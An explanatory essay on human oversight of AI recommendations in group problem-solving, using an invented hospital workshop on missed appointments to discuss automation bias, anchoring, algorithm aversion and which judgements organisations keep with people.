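# Human oversight of AI recommendations in organisational problem-solving: which judgements people keep and how they lose them

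## What it means to oversee AI in a group that is solving a problem

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means watching an AI system and stepping in when its output, or how someone uses it, would cause harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity in which someone has the job of monitoring the system and the means to intervene, and does the job well if harms become rarer or less severe. Most research on oversight concerns high-risk decisions, such as a radiologist reading a scan alongside an AI system's output. According to *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), oversight of less critical tasks is likely to become more prominent and to fall to a wider range of people.

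Group problem-solving inside an organisation is often a task of that kind. For example, a dozen people meet to work out what to do about long queues, staff turnover or a failing service, and someone runs the meetings. The group frames the problem, gathers views about it, sorts those views, generates options, estimates what each option would do, and chooses. In practice the order is loose, because a group that has begun to estimate effects often finds that it framed the problem badly and goes back. AI can now do part of the work at every stage, but the organisation expects its people to keep setting the direction and making the value judgements.

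### An invented hospital group

In an invented example, a hospital group runs outpatient clinics on several sites, and too many patients miss their appointments. Each missed appointment wastes a clinician's time, and the patient may be getting sicker at home. The director of outpatient services asks patients and staff why it happens and receives 600 written comments. The director then holds a workshop for 12 people, including booking clerks, nurses, doctors, a finance manager and some patients. The workshop produces 40 proposals, ranging from a second text-message reminder to a volunteer driver scheme, but there is only enough money for 5 of them.

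An outside facilitator runs the process. An AI system sorts the comments into themes, drafts some of the proposals, and gives each of the 40 a score, which is its estimate of how many missed appointments the proposal would prevent in a year. The director signs off the final five and answers to the hospital's board for them.

### Agreeing what the problem is

A group that sets out to solve a problem often has not yet agreed what the problem is. Operational researchers developed problem structuring methods for situations where this disagreement prevents any calculation from starting. In these methods, a facilitator helps the group agree on its problem before trying to solve it.

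Soft systems methodology, which Peter Checkland developed at Lancaster University, is among the best-known methods for group problem-solving. The group starts with a situation that bothers people and draws it, conflicts included, in a "rich picture". It then writes a root definition, a sentence or two defining one relevant system: what the system turns into what, who runs it, who owns it, who benefits or suffers from it, what constrains it, and the worldview in which it makes sense. The group works out the minimum set of activities such a system would need, compares that model with what happens in practice, looks for changes that are both feasible and desirable, and acts. Lehaney and Paul (1996), in *Soft Systems Methodology and Simulation Modeling*, illustrate these seven stages with a hospital outpatients department and note that a group may start at any stage and repeat the process.

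Values come in through the "view of the world". The finance manager in the invented workshop might define outpatient booking as a system that turns clinic hours into completed appointments. A nurse might define it as a system that gets ill people seen in time. Overbooking, in which clerks give out more slots than the clinic has because some patients will stay away, is a decent solution to the finance manager's problem. It does nothing to solve the nurse's, because the patients who stay away still go unseen. Both count the same missed appointments, so the group cannot use attendance data to decide which definition to adopt.

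*A case of an intervention in an outpatients department* (Lehaney, Clarke and Paul, 1999) describes a British National Health Service hospital that worked this way without AI. The soft systems project there led to a procedure for reducing unexpected non-attendance and to simple booking rules, after which patients waited less time in the clinic. This is one case, reported by the people who ran it. They thought the approach was probably viable where the investigators work unpaid, but possibly too slow and expensive for paid consultants. That concern largely explains why AI appeals to people who do this work.

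A facilitator designs and runs a group's process without deciding its content. Under the International Association of Facilitators' *Statement of Values & Code of Ethics* (2004), members practise "stewardship of process and impartiality toward content". The hospital's facilitator may settle, in dialogue with the group, that people write down ideas before they speak, how long each stage lasts and how the voting works. Others decide whether overbooking is acceptable and which five proposals get the money. The division is not strict. The association concedes in the same code that anything a facilitator does may affect the process, and it lets members offer subject knowledge that the group lacks and needs if they first explain that they are changing role.

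AI makes that proviso somewhat harder to meet. A facilitator who arrives with nine themes that a machine drew from 600 comments has contributed content. They may well not notice, because preparing the wall charts has always counted as process.

### Clustering, prediction and generation

AI gives a problem-solving group three kinds of output. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that is trained on text and can write, summarise and classify language. A single LLM can produce all three kinds, sometimes in one answer, so they are types of output rather than separate programs.

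Clustering groups similar texts. A typical program turns each comment into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for comments on similar subjects, and then groups the comments whose numbers are close. If one patient writes that nobody picked up the phone when they tried to cancel, and another writes that the line just rang and they gave up, a good program will group the two comments even though they share few words. An older technique, topic modelling, relies on which words tend to occur together. Yearworth (2024), in *Machine learning processes relevant to the development of a Problem Structuring Platform*, argues for applying it to very large collections of documents, as a step towards preliminary maps of causes that a group can then work on. With an LLM, the job usually splits into theme generation (listing the themes found across many texts) and theme mapping (marking which themes each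 text contains).

However, comments are always similar in some particular respect. A comment about bus fares belongs with one about parking charges if the theme is cost, but with one about infrequent buses if the theme is transport, and the two groupings suggest different remedies.

Prediction supplies a score or forecast for something nobody has yet observed. Gaube and colleagues use the example of a tool that examines a CT scan of the head and gives the probability of a bleed. For the hospital group, the prediction is the number of appointments a proposal would save per year. How much to trust an estimate depends on where it came from, but the group can't tell that from the figures alone, which appear in the same column to the same number of digits. An estimate for a second text reminder can draw on years of the hospital's own booking records. The hospital has never had volunteer drivers,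 so the estimate for that proposal has to come from experience elsewhere or from an LLM's general impression.

Generation supplies new text, ideas or diagrams. White and Barbrook-Johnson (2025) explain in *Guidance on using large language models to extract cause-and-effect pairs from texts* that an LLM breaks the prompt into tokens, which are fragments of a few characters each, and then predicts one token after another to build a response. In their toy example, a model completes a sentence about staying indoors with "raining" because that is the most likely word, although the day may be cold and dry. By the same logic, an LLM asked to explain missed appointments without any local facts will tend to give the reasons that are common in writing on the subject.

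White and Barbrook-Johnson use LLMs to pull pairs of causes and effects out of policy documents. An analyst can draw the pairs as boxes joined by arrows to make a causal map, another common tool in problem structuring. They insist that such a map is only a starting point for further work with people, because it is likely to contain errors and omissions. They tested GPT-4o, and the much better models released since then probably make fewer plain errors. But a better model can still lack local knowledge. If the bus to the invented hospital's eye clinic stopped running in March, even the best model will not put that on the map unless somebody tells it or it can look it up.

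| Stage | In the hospital group | What AI can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Deciding what kind of problem missed appointments are | Generation: draft problem statements, first causal maps |
| Gathering views | Collecting 600 comments | Generation: survey and interview questions |
| Grouping | Turning the comments into themes | Clustering |
| Generating options | Arriving at 40 proposals | Generation: further proposals, rewordings |
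| Estimating effects | Asking what each proposal would achieve | Prediction |
| Choosing | Picking 5 | Prediction: a ranking by score; generation: a written recommendation |

Facilitators themselves have similar expectations. The International Association of Facilitators' *AI and the future of facilitation* lists helping with surveys and interviews, organising large amounts of input, offering insights into themes, and producing workshop materials. It is a call to action for members, so it is evidence of what the profession hopes to do with AI but provides little evidence of how well any of it works.

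### In the loop, on the loop, over the loop

The usual advice for all of these uses is to "keep a human in the loop". Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase to aviation, where the person guards against unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions, and to machine learning, where the person's input also helps to train the model. In the strict sense, a human in the loop must review or approve an AI output before it takes effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also describes a person on the loop, who monitors the system and intervenes in exceptional cases, and a person over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews totals.

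When the AI sorts the 600 comments into themes, the facilitator is in the loop if they have to confirm every placement before the themes reach the workshop. The facilitator is on the loop if the themes go directly onto the shared screen while they watch and can move a comment or remove a theme. The director is over the loop, because they told the team at the start that the themes must keep patients' comments apart from staff comments, and they look only at the count for each theme at the end.

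Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a sharper test by asking what happens if the person does nothing. If no output takes effect, the person is a gate and is in the loop; if the output takes effect anyway, the person is a switch and is on the loop. A well-known scale of automation places "the computer acts if the human approves" one small step from "the computer acts unless the human vetoes it in time", but Baum and Laux argue that the two differ in kind. They have no separate "over the loop" category, and they count setting rules beforehand and reviewing results afterwards as two further ways of being on the loop. The label seems to matter less than the point about timing, which is that neither the rule nor the later review lets the director alter one particular decision before it takes effect.

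Each position has drawbacks. Approval gives the strongest control in principle but is the slowest, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that it decays into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Monitoring works only if some signal distinguishes a bad output from an unusual one. Reviewing totals works at any volume but finds harm to individuals late. A person's position also determines what they can see. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in carrying it out. The director who approved "sort the comments by cause" cannot tell that comment 212 was put in the wrong pile.

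### Errors of reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion and discount evidence against it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that it leads people to act on incorrect advice and to overlook problems that a system fails to flag. Experimenters have found it in settings from cockpits to medical diagnosis. In the hospital workshop, the AI might label its largest pile of comments "patients forget", even though several come from people who remembered but could not get time off work. A group showing automation bias would treat those comments as exceptions instead of doubting the label.

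The bias produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on AI advice that is wrong. Suppose the AI gives the second text reminder the top score because clinics that already send two reminders have fewer missed appointments. A booking clerk points out that those are also the clinics with evening hours, which would explain the difference just as well. The group funds the reminder because of its score, and attendance does not change.

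An omission error is missing a problem because the AI did not flag it. For example, eleven of the 600 comments come from people who could not read their appointment letter because it was in English. The AI splits these comments among "letters", "staff" and "other", so no theme about language appears and the workshop never discusses interpreters or translation. Omission errors are the harder kind to notice afterwards because the group never has a chance to decide anything about the missed problem.

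People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, of rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. The AI forecasts from two years of the hospital's records that letting patients cancel by text would free several hundred slots for others. A doctor in the workshop dismisses the forecast, saying that a computer cannot know these patients, but would have accepted the same figure from the hospital's analyst. Doubts about the records would be reasonable, but this is algorithm aversion because the doctor objects only to the forecast's source.

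Appropriate reliance means accepting AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A workshop relies appropriately both times if it accepts the sound forecast about cancelling by text and rejects the score for the second reminder after hearing from the clerk. Rejecting the score is an override, a decision that departs from the AI's recommendation.

Counting overrides does not show whether a group relies on the AI appropriately, because overriding helps only if people can tell which scores are wrong. Suppose that 36 of the 40 scores are sound and 4 are badly wrong. A group that accepts them all handles 36 correctly without exercising any oversight. A group that rejects 4 at random to look vigilant will, on average, catch 0.4 bad scores and throw out 3.6 good ones, so it handles only about 33 correctly.

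The definition also assumes that advice can be right or wrong, which fits forecasts better than it fits most workshop material. Mitchell and colleagues observe that open-ended output often has no single correct answer to check it against. For example, "cost" and "transport" may both be fair themes for the bus-fare comment. Someone then has to ask whether the grouping serves the group's purpose, which they can do only if they have that purpose in mind.

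### Present without judging

This makes human approval, the usual safeguard, weaker than it sounds. Under the strictest arrangement, the hospital would have the facilitator approve all 600 placements, which would take 3 hours and 20 minutes at 20 seconds a comment. If the facilitator had only one hour on the evening before the workshop, that would leave 6 seconds a comment, barely enough to read a short one, but the log would still show 600 approvals.

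Baum and Laux conclude that a person who must click "approve" on every item, and does so without real judgement, is in the loop but is not an overseer. Someone on the loop, who has prepared for the work and can step in, may protect people better. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which an organisation gives people the responsibility for preventing harm without the power to prevent it. The hospital's director is exposed to this because the board will hold the director to account for five proposals whose scores nobody at the hospital can reconstruct.

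Lack of time is the simpler problem. Even a person with plenty of time can lack an independent view to compare with the machine's. Baum and Laux distinguish people who could in principle have reached the same judgement by other means from people whose judgement has come to depend on how the system represents things. One of their examples is an intensive-care clinician who has worked with an AI warning system for so long that its models have reshaped the clinician's own sense of which patients are in danger. That influence remains even when the clinician overrides an alert.

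A milder version of this can probably happen in an afternoon. Once nine themes are on the wall, 12 people discuss missed appointments in terms of those nine. They will not discuss the patients who could not read their letters, even if they argue hard, reject half of the AI's proposals and go home feeling that they were in charge.

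## Why people accept wrong AI output

Engineers and psychologists were studying this problem decades before language models were used to sort comments. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants where automatic controls ran the process and a human operator watched them. Companies install such controls because they do the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check their work. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the operator cannot follow its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. The operator's skill also fades with disuse.

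One classic remedy was to make operators keep a log, so that they had to look at the instruments. Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Likewise, the facilitator's log of 600 approvals does not show that anyone took in what was being approved.

### Students in a flight simulator

The term "automation bias" comes from the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who studied it in aviation in the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight short simulated flights. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, reported each waypoint they passed, and pressed a button when a gauge went into the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this half that the gauges were always right but the aid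 was sometimes wrong. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave the wrong instruction on another six.

The students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events on average, while those without it missed 0.18 of the same six. The aided students also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions on average, although instruments on the same screen contradicted them, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

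Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the gap as cause for alarm about modern cockpits. However, the aided students did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7 for the unaided students. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the other 12. Whether the aid was worth using depends on what those 12 events were.

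The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 81% of the time when it was right 94% of the time. They already expected errors, so a notice saying that the system can make mistakes would have told them nothing new.

Someone can follow a wrong instruction from a machine because they never looked at the gauge, because they looked but believed the machine instead, or because they looked without taking in the reading. Alberdi (2009) objects to the word "over-reliance" on roughly the grounds that it hides this variety of causes, so organisations respond with training or new procedures that address only some of them. The causes are therefore worth considering separately, although most real errors probably have more than one.

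### Disagreeing is more work

Agreeing with a machine usually takes less effort than correcting it. The hospital's facilitator can accept the AI's choice of theme for a comment with one click, but to reject it they have to read the comment properly and find a better one.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants as evidence that this matters. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed online workers in the United States ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI". The workers had to say whether each figure was right. Half of them only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to type in the correct one. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand to control the errors.

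Beck and colleagues found that workers who had to type a correction made fewer corrections and let more wrong figures through, which is the result cited in the safety report. But accuracy did not suffer. It was 68% when corrections were compulsory and 66% when they were not, and the difference disappeared in a statistical model that adjusted for who the workers were and how long they took. The extra work had also discouraged people from "correcting" figures that were right. Effort seems to discourage both right and wrong corrections, so the harm depends on how often the corrections would have been right.

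Just over 1,200 of the workers had also answered a survey about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those who liked AI missed more errors, and the sceptics were more accurate overall. But four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong, which favoured the sceptics, and they also rejected more of the correct figures. If 36 of the hospital's 40 scores are sound, rejecting figures so readily could easily do more harm than good, so these results don't justify picking sceptics as checkers.

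The breakdown by type of error may be the most useful result for a workshop. Workers caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they could not recognise without applying the reporting rules. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no difference, perhaps because it was too small, or because people were already trying and did not know enough. Anyone can see that a comment about parking is in the wrong pile, but it may take a booking clerk to see that "I never got the letter" is about a clinic that changes its dates at short notice.

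The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it cannot show how many of these mistakes the AI label caused.

### Rare errors lower vigilance

Bainbridge drew on earlier laboratory studies of vigilance, which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Bainbridge added that once automatic controls have worked acceptably for a long time, operators will not monitor them effectively.

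People may check a system less carefully when it is more accurate. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If 12 of the hospital's 600 comments are in the wrong pile, a facilitator who spends 20 seconds on each comment will go about 17 minutes between errors, and will probably be skimming by the time the next one appears.

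It is unclear how quickly reliable output makes people less careful. Beck and colleagues gave half of their workers three correct AI figures first and the other half three wrong ones, and both groups handled the next seven in the same way. Three correct answers therefore do not seem to be enough to make people less careful. Ten tables are far too few to test Bainbridge's claim, which concerned long periods of reliable service.

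Checking less can be sensible, because checking a reliable tool as closely as an unreliable one wastes time. It becomes a problem when the few remaining errors do serious harm or fall on the same people. An AI that misfiles only the eleven comments from patients who could not read their letters has a very low error rate, but it removes one cause of missed appointments from the discussion.

### Fluent answers and "cognitive surrender"

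The students' simulator gave them terse instructions, whereas an LLM gives its answer in well-organised prose, with reasons. People often take this kind of writing as a sign of competence. That is fairly sensible when the writer is a person, because someone who does not understand a subject usually struggles to write clearly about it. It is a much weaker sign with an LLM, whose wrong answers can be as well written as its right ones.

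Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps reasoning about it. They argue that fluent and confident output makes people less likely to stop and think, but they did not test this by comparing fluent answers with clumsy ones. Their three preregistered experiments measured how often people adopt a chatbot's wrong answers, with 1,372 participants in total, including a small online replication.

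Participants answered seven questions, each designed to have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult or ignore a chatbot, based on GPT-4o, that appeared beside each question. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation either way.

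In the first experiment, a laboratory study of 359 people, participants with access to the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed its correct answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%. People who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident than the others.

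Later experiments added a 30-second limit per question, and then both payment for correct answers and immediate feedback on each answer. The table shows the percentage of questions participants answered correctly.

| Experiment and condition | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: laboratory | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| 2: no time limit* | 46.9 | 80.0 | 20.4 |
| 2: 30 seconds* | 32.6 | 71.3 | 12.1 |
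| 3: no payment or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| 3: payment and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

*In experiment 2, the two chatbot columns cover only people who used the chatbot at least twice.

The finding that people adopted four in five of the chatbot's wrong answers overstates the harm it did. Its wrong answer was the one people tend to think of unaided, and the group without a chatbot got more than half of the questions wrong, so many of those who followed the faulty chatbot would have given the same answer alone. The people who chose to consult it may also have been the ones who were stuck. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5%, which is still large, is a fairer measure of the harm because the experiment randomised who had a chatbot and when it was wrong.

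Time pressure lowered accuracy everywhere, but it did not make people consult the chatbot more, and there was no reliable evidence that it changed how well they told good advice from bad. With only 30 seconds, regular users of a correct chatbot still did much better than unaided people with no time limit, but when the chatbot was wrong, hardly anyone had time to recover from the error.

With payment and feedback, people rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers after consulting it, up from 20%, and followed its correct answers slightly more often. Shaw and Nave consider this a partial cure, but the table gives some reason for caution. The incentives also made unaided people far more accurate. Compared with working alone, consulting a wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by about 12 points without incentives and about 19 points with them. The unaided figures in this experiment rest on one question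 per person, so the increase may be noise, but there is no sign that the harm shrank. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the payment from that of the feedback. A workshop could arrange some equivalent of the payment but not of the feedback, because the hospital will not learn whether a proposal worked until a year later, if at all.

### From puzzles to professional work

It is unclear how much of this carries over to people doing their jobs. The chatbot was designed to get half of the questions wrong, and its errors were the most tempting ones available. Few organisations would keep a tool like that once they had noticed. On the other hand, participants could check any answer with a minute of careful thought, which nobody can do with a forecast of how many appointments a volunteer driver scheme will save.

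People who know the work and care about the result may also behave differently from volunteers solving puzzles. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four all used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. Three studies with experts on realistic tasks did find the bias, but it was much weaker. Five of the nine recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who had neither knowledge of the task nor a stake in it. The survey suggests that lack of incentive explains much of the difference. That is plausible, but the experts in these studies also had more incentive, which makes the two effects hard to separate, and the bonus that Beck and colleagues offered had no effect.

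Shaw and Nave note that surrender is not inherently irrational, since deferring to a system that is statistically better than the person may be the best policy. Their results support this. In the first experiment the chatbot was right about half the time, and people with access to it still averaged about 51% correct, against 46% for those without. If people kept using it in the same way, it would improve their results as long as it was right on more than about 36% of the questions. Today's models would do far better than that on such puzzles.

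A high rate of acceptance is not by itself evidence that something has gone wrong. Shaw and Nave worry that people may not know when or why they have deferred. This matters to the hospital's director, who has to give the board reasons and cannot do so if nobody worked them out. The case for deferring also applies only to questions that the system can answer better than people can. A model may forecast attendance better than the finance manager does, but it cannot be better in the same sense at deciding how much overbooking is fair to patients.

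### A number that pulls

Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgements to shift towards information they saw earlier. It differs from accepting a wrong answer outright, because an anchored person may reject the machine's figure and still choose one closer to it than they would have chosen without seeing it.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured both effects in 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with predictions from a working AI model, which were very accurate for about half of the images and substantially wrong for the others. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second time limit.

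Without time pressure, the AI's help reduced the experts' typical error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. To count automation bias, the researchers used a threshold of 25%, the proportion of tumour cells that one kind of DNA sequencing requires. In 38 of the 560 aided estimates, or 7%, an expert moved from the correct side of the threshold to the wrong side, matching the AI's prediction. In 29, an expert moved from the wrong side to the correct side, again matching the AI. More of the switches towards the AI's side were therefore wrong than right, even though the estimates improved on average. The 7% also understates how persuasive a wrong prediction is, because the 560 estimates include those where the AI was correct.

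To study anchoring, the researchers modelled each final estimate as a mixture of the expert's earlier estimate, with a weight of 0.55, and the AI's prediction, with a weight of 0.44. If an expert first said 20% and the AI then said 40%, those weights would put the final estimate near 29% (leaving out the model's constant term). The expert has not adopted the AI's answer and may feel that they resisted it, but their estimate has crossed the threshold.

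On average, the experts gave the AI's advice a weight of 0.44, close to the half that a person should give independent advice under a benchmark cited by Rosbach and colleagues. The better evidence of bias is that the AI's advice still influenced experts' estimates, though less strongly, when its prediction was worse than their own. Under the ten-second limit, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Wrong reversals were no more frequent, but the estimates involved were further from the truth. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, which protects them from its errors but also means they miss some of its good advice.

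Some of the 38 reversals may be ordinary inconsistency, because pathologists' estimates vary anyway and no group did the task twice without AI. Part of the 0.44 may reflect that the expert and the AI were looking at the same cells.

Anchoring is probably the mechanism a workshop is least likely to notice. Suppose the clerks and nurses would have guessed, if asked first, that volunteer drivers could prevent 40 missed appointments a year. The AI's figure is 120. The group calls that absurd and settles on 80. The minutes will record an override, although the AI's figure has doubled the group's estimate. One form of cognitive forcing is meant to prevent this by having people write down their own figure before they see the AI's.

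### Sharing responsibility with the machine

A person may also check less because part of the responsibility seems to rest with the machine. Skitka asked the students whether the aid had let them "off-load responsibility". Shaw and Nave include responsibility in their definition of surrender but did not measure it.

The best evidence comes from professional pilots. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, whose main instruments are computer displays, fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making some of the pilots formally accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who reported feeling accountable, whichever group they were in, double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only afterwards, and conscientious pilots may simply be more likely both to feel accountable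 and to check their instruments. Still, the study suggests that naming the director as responsible will not by itself make the director check the scores more carefully. In a workshop, people can also leave the checking to one another.

Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" cues that had been absent but that they would have expected to see. Staff who are asked afterwards whether they checked the AI's output may likewise give a sincere but wrong answer.

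### Cadets who resisted bad advice

Some groups accept bad advice much less often than others. Kahn and colleagues ran an experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared them with 702 people from nine countries, aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022 for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random, and came with a statement that its source had either completed extensive testing and training or was still undergoing it.

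In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. For only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested source as for an untested one, while the public changed theirs almost equally often for both.

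This is evidence that automation bias is not a fixed human trait. It is weaker evidence that military training reduces the bias, which Kahn and colleagues suggest but say they cannot prove. The cadets volunteered, and they answered three years later than the public, after chatbots had become familiar. They were also better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of the aircraft in the practice rounds, while the public identified 52%, which is close to chance. Practice scores did not predict bias in the statistical model, but someone who is mostly guessing has little reason to keep their first answer.

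Kahn and colleagues also report far more algorithm aversion than automation bias in both groups, with aversion at 44.4% for the cadets and 45.1% for the public. These figures are doubtful, though if they were right, rejecting correct AI advice would be a bigger problem than accepting wrong advice, the reverse of the usual worry. They counted a response as aversion when the AI was right and the person did not switch, and they describe limiting the count to advice that contradicted the person's first answer. But their totals, 516 rounds for the cadets and 1,592 for the public, are close to the number of all easy rounds with AI advice. If the count does cover all of those rounds, many of the participants counted as averse were already right and had nothing to change.

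The label is also questionable, because the cadets changed their answers about as often in response to the AI (6.5%) as to the human analyst (6.1%). The experiment mostly shows people keeping their first answer, whoever disagrees with it.

The experiment could not measure omission errors, because participants could revise an answer only when they received advice. The cadets' good record therefore covers only wrong advice they were given. The hospital cannot infer from it whether people like them would notice that a list of nine themes has none about language.

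## Deciding in advance which judgements stay with people

In most of the experiments above, people went wrong after looking at an AI's answer. A group can settle some of its judgements before the AI gives one. The hospital's director and facilitator could start by listing the judgements the work will require and marking each in one of three ways. "May make" means the AI's answer stands unless somebody objects. "May inform" means people write down their own view, then decide with the AI's suggestions in front of them. "Must not make" means people make and record the decision before they see any relevant AI output.

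| Judgement | In the hospital group | Mark | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary of the problem | Whether the project also covers patients who could not read their letter | May inform | Suggest other definitions |
| Whose knowledge counts | Whether a clerk's account can outweigh the booking data | Must not make | Later, count the comments from each clinic |
| Objectives | What the five proposals are supposed to achieve | May inform | Suggest objectives the group has missed |
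| Weights | How much savings matter compared with fairness | Must not make | Later, show how the ranking changes with the weights |
| Acceptable trade-offs | Whether some patients may wait longer so that clinics run full | Must not make | Later, estimate who would wait longer |
| Sufficient agreement | How many of the 12 must support the final list | Must not make | Later, count the votes |
| Totals | Multiplying scores by weights and adding them up | May make | Do the sum |

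Weights and acceptable trade-offs are easy to confuse. Weights allow a large enough gain on one objective to make up for a loss on another, while a limit on trade-offs rules out some losses whatever the gain. One such limit is a rule against funding anything that keeps patients waiting for more than an hour.

None of the studies below tested whether making such a list leads to better decisions. The case for making one rests on what tends to happen when a group leaves these judgements open and ends up using an AI's output in their place.

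### Authority rather than ability

One way to fill in the table is to give AI whatever it does well and people the rest. The facilitator Holger Nauheimer proposed something like this in a draft manifesto in late 2025, in which humans sense emotions and atmosphere while AI detects patterns and structure. In *Some thoughts on a Human-AI facilitation Manifesto*, Corrigan (2025) objected that this treats people and AI as equals, and added that people are also exceptionally good at spotting patterns. Nauheimer replied that he does not always see the patterns.

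They could argue about that for a long time, and the answer would change with each new model. Another line of the same draft, "Clarity is not authority", gives a more durable reason for keeping a judgement with people, because it would still apply if a model sorted all 600 comments perfectly.

Will Allen makes a similar case in Learning for Sustainability's *AI and the authority of the first synthesis*, listing four matters that AI may influence but should not define: who has standing in a conversation, whose knowledge counts, which trade-offs are acceptable, and when a group has reached enough agreement. These are questions of legitimacy and responsibility, and an AI system does not share accountability for the answers. Patients who lose out can complain to the hospital's director, and the board can demand an explanation, even if the director chooses worse weights than a good model would.

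Of the four judgements, whose knowledge counts is probably the easiest to settle by accident, because AI works with what people have written down. Allen points out that a transcript may preserve what people said without showing what was difficult to say. The 600 comments also leave out anyone who never heard of the request for them. Some comments may have passed through an AI, for example because a patient used one to translate. Allen suggests asking what such a contribution is evidence of, since a text polished with AI may not show someone's first reaction. But if the hospital discarded these comments, it would lose the views of some of the patients who could not read their letters.

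Deciding the boundary of the problem is reserved for people less firmly than other judgements, because people have their own weaknesses there. *When humans and large language models collaborate, problem-finding illuminates* (Sabbah and Li, 2025) reviews research on how people find and define problems. People often settle for the first definition that seems good enough, or start on solutions before they have explored the problem. Sabbah and Li propose using LLMs to suggest alternative definitions while people keep the judgement. This division of labour is plausible, but the paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how well it works.

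### An AI draft that helped a team

Allen describes working with a small team on a strategy for a field the team knew well. The discussion kept returning to how they already organised the work. Allen asked an AI tool for a first draft, leaving out confidential notes and unreviewed stakeholder input. The draft lacked context and was not ready to use, but it covered a wider range of functions and practical requirements than the team had named.

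Allen told the team that an AI had written the draft. Until then it had been unclear whose point of view it represented. Once the team knew, they seemed better able to treat it as something to test. They corrected the language, added context, cut what did not fit and reshaped the rest.

This is a single case reported by the person who ran it, and no second team received the same draft without the disclosure. The disclosure may have mattered less than the team's knowledge of the field and the time it had to rewrite. Allen concedes that a group with less time or support could easily have accepted the same draft too quickly.

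The Learning for Sustainability essay also distinguishes improving a draft from challenging it. If the facilitator hands out a page headed "Why patients forget" and asks for comments, people will mostly fix the wording. They are more likely to question the heading if the facilitator asks what is missing, what looks too tidy and what another group would say differently.

### Objectives written by AI

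An objective is fundamental if the people deciding care about it for its own sake, and a means objective if it matters only because it helps to achieve something else. For the hospital, "answer the phone faster" is a means objective, because its purpose is to let patients cancel so that someone else can have the slot. "Treat patients before they get worse" is much closer to being fundamental. Means objectives help people think up proposals, but a group that scores proposals on them will count the same benefit several times.

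In *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, Simon and Siebert tested whether AI can write a usable set of objectives. They took six papers from the journal *Decision Analysis* in which experienced analysts had set out objectives for an organisation or a policy, on subjects from evacuating large buildings to developing drugs. For each subject, they gave GPT-4o Mini a simple request and, separately, a detailed one that explained nine properties of a good set and told the model to leave out means objectives. They scored the 12 resulting sets from 1 to 7 on each property, using the published objectives as a benchmark. At least one of each original paper's authors reviewed the scores.

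| Property | What it requires | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Understandable | Everyone affected can follow it | 6.25 |
| Controllable | The choice of option can affect it | 5 |
| Measurable | There is a clear way to measure it | 5 |
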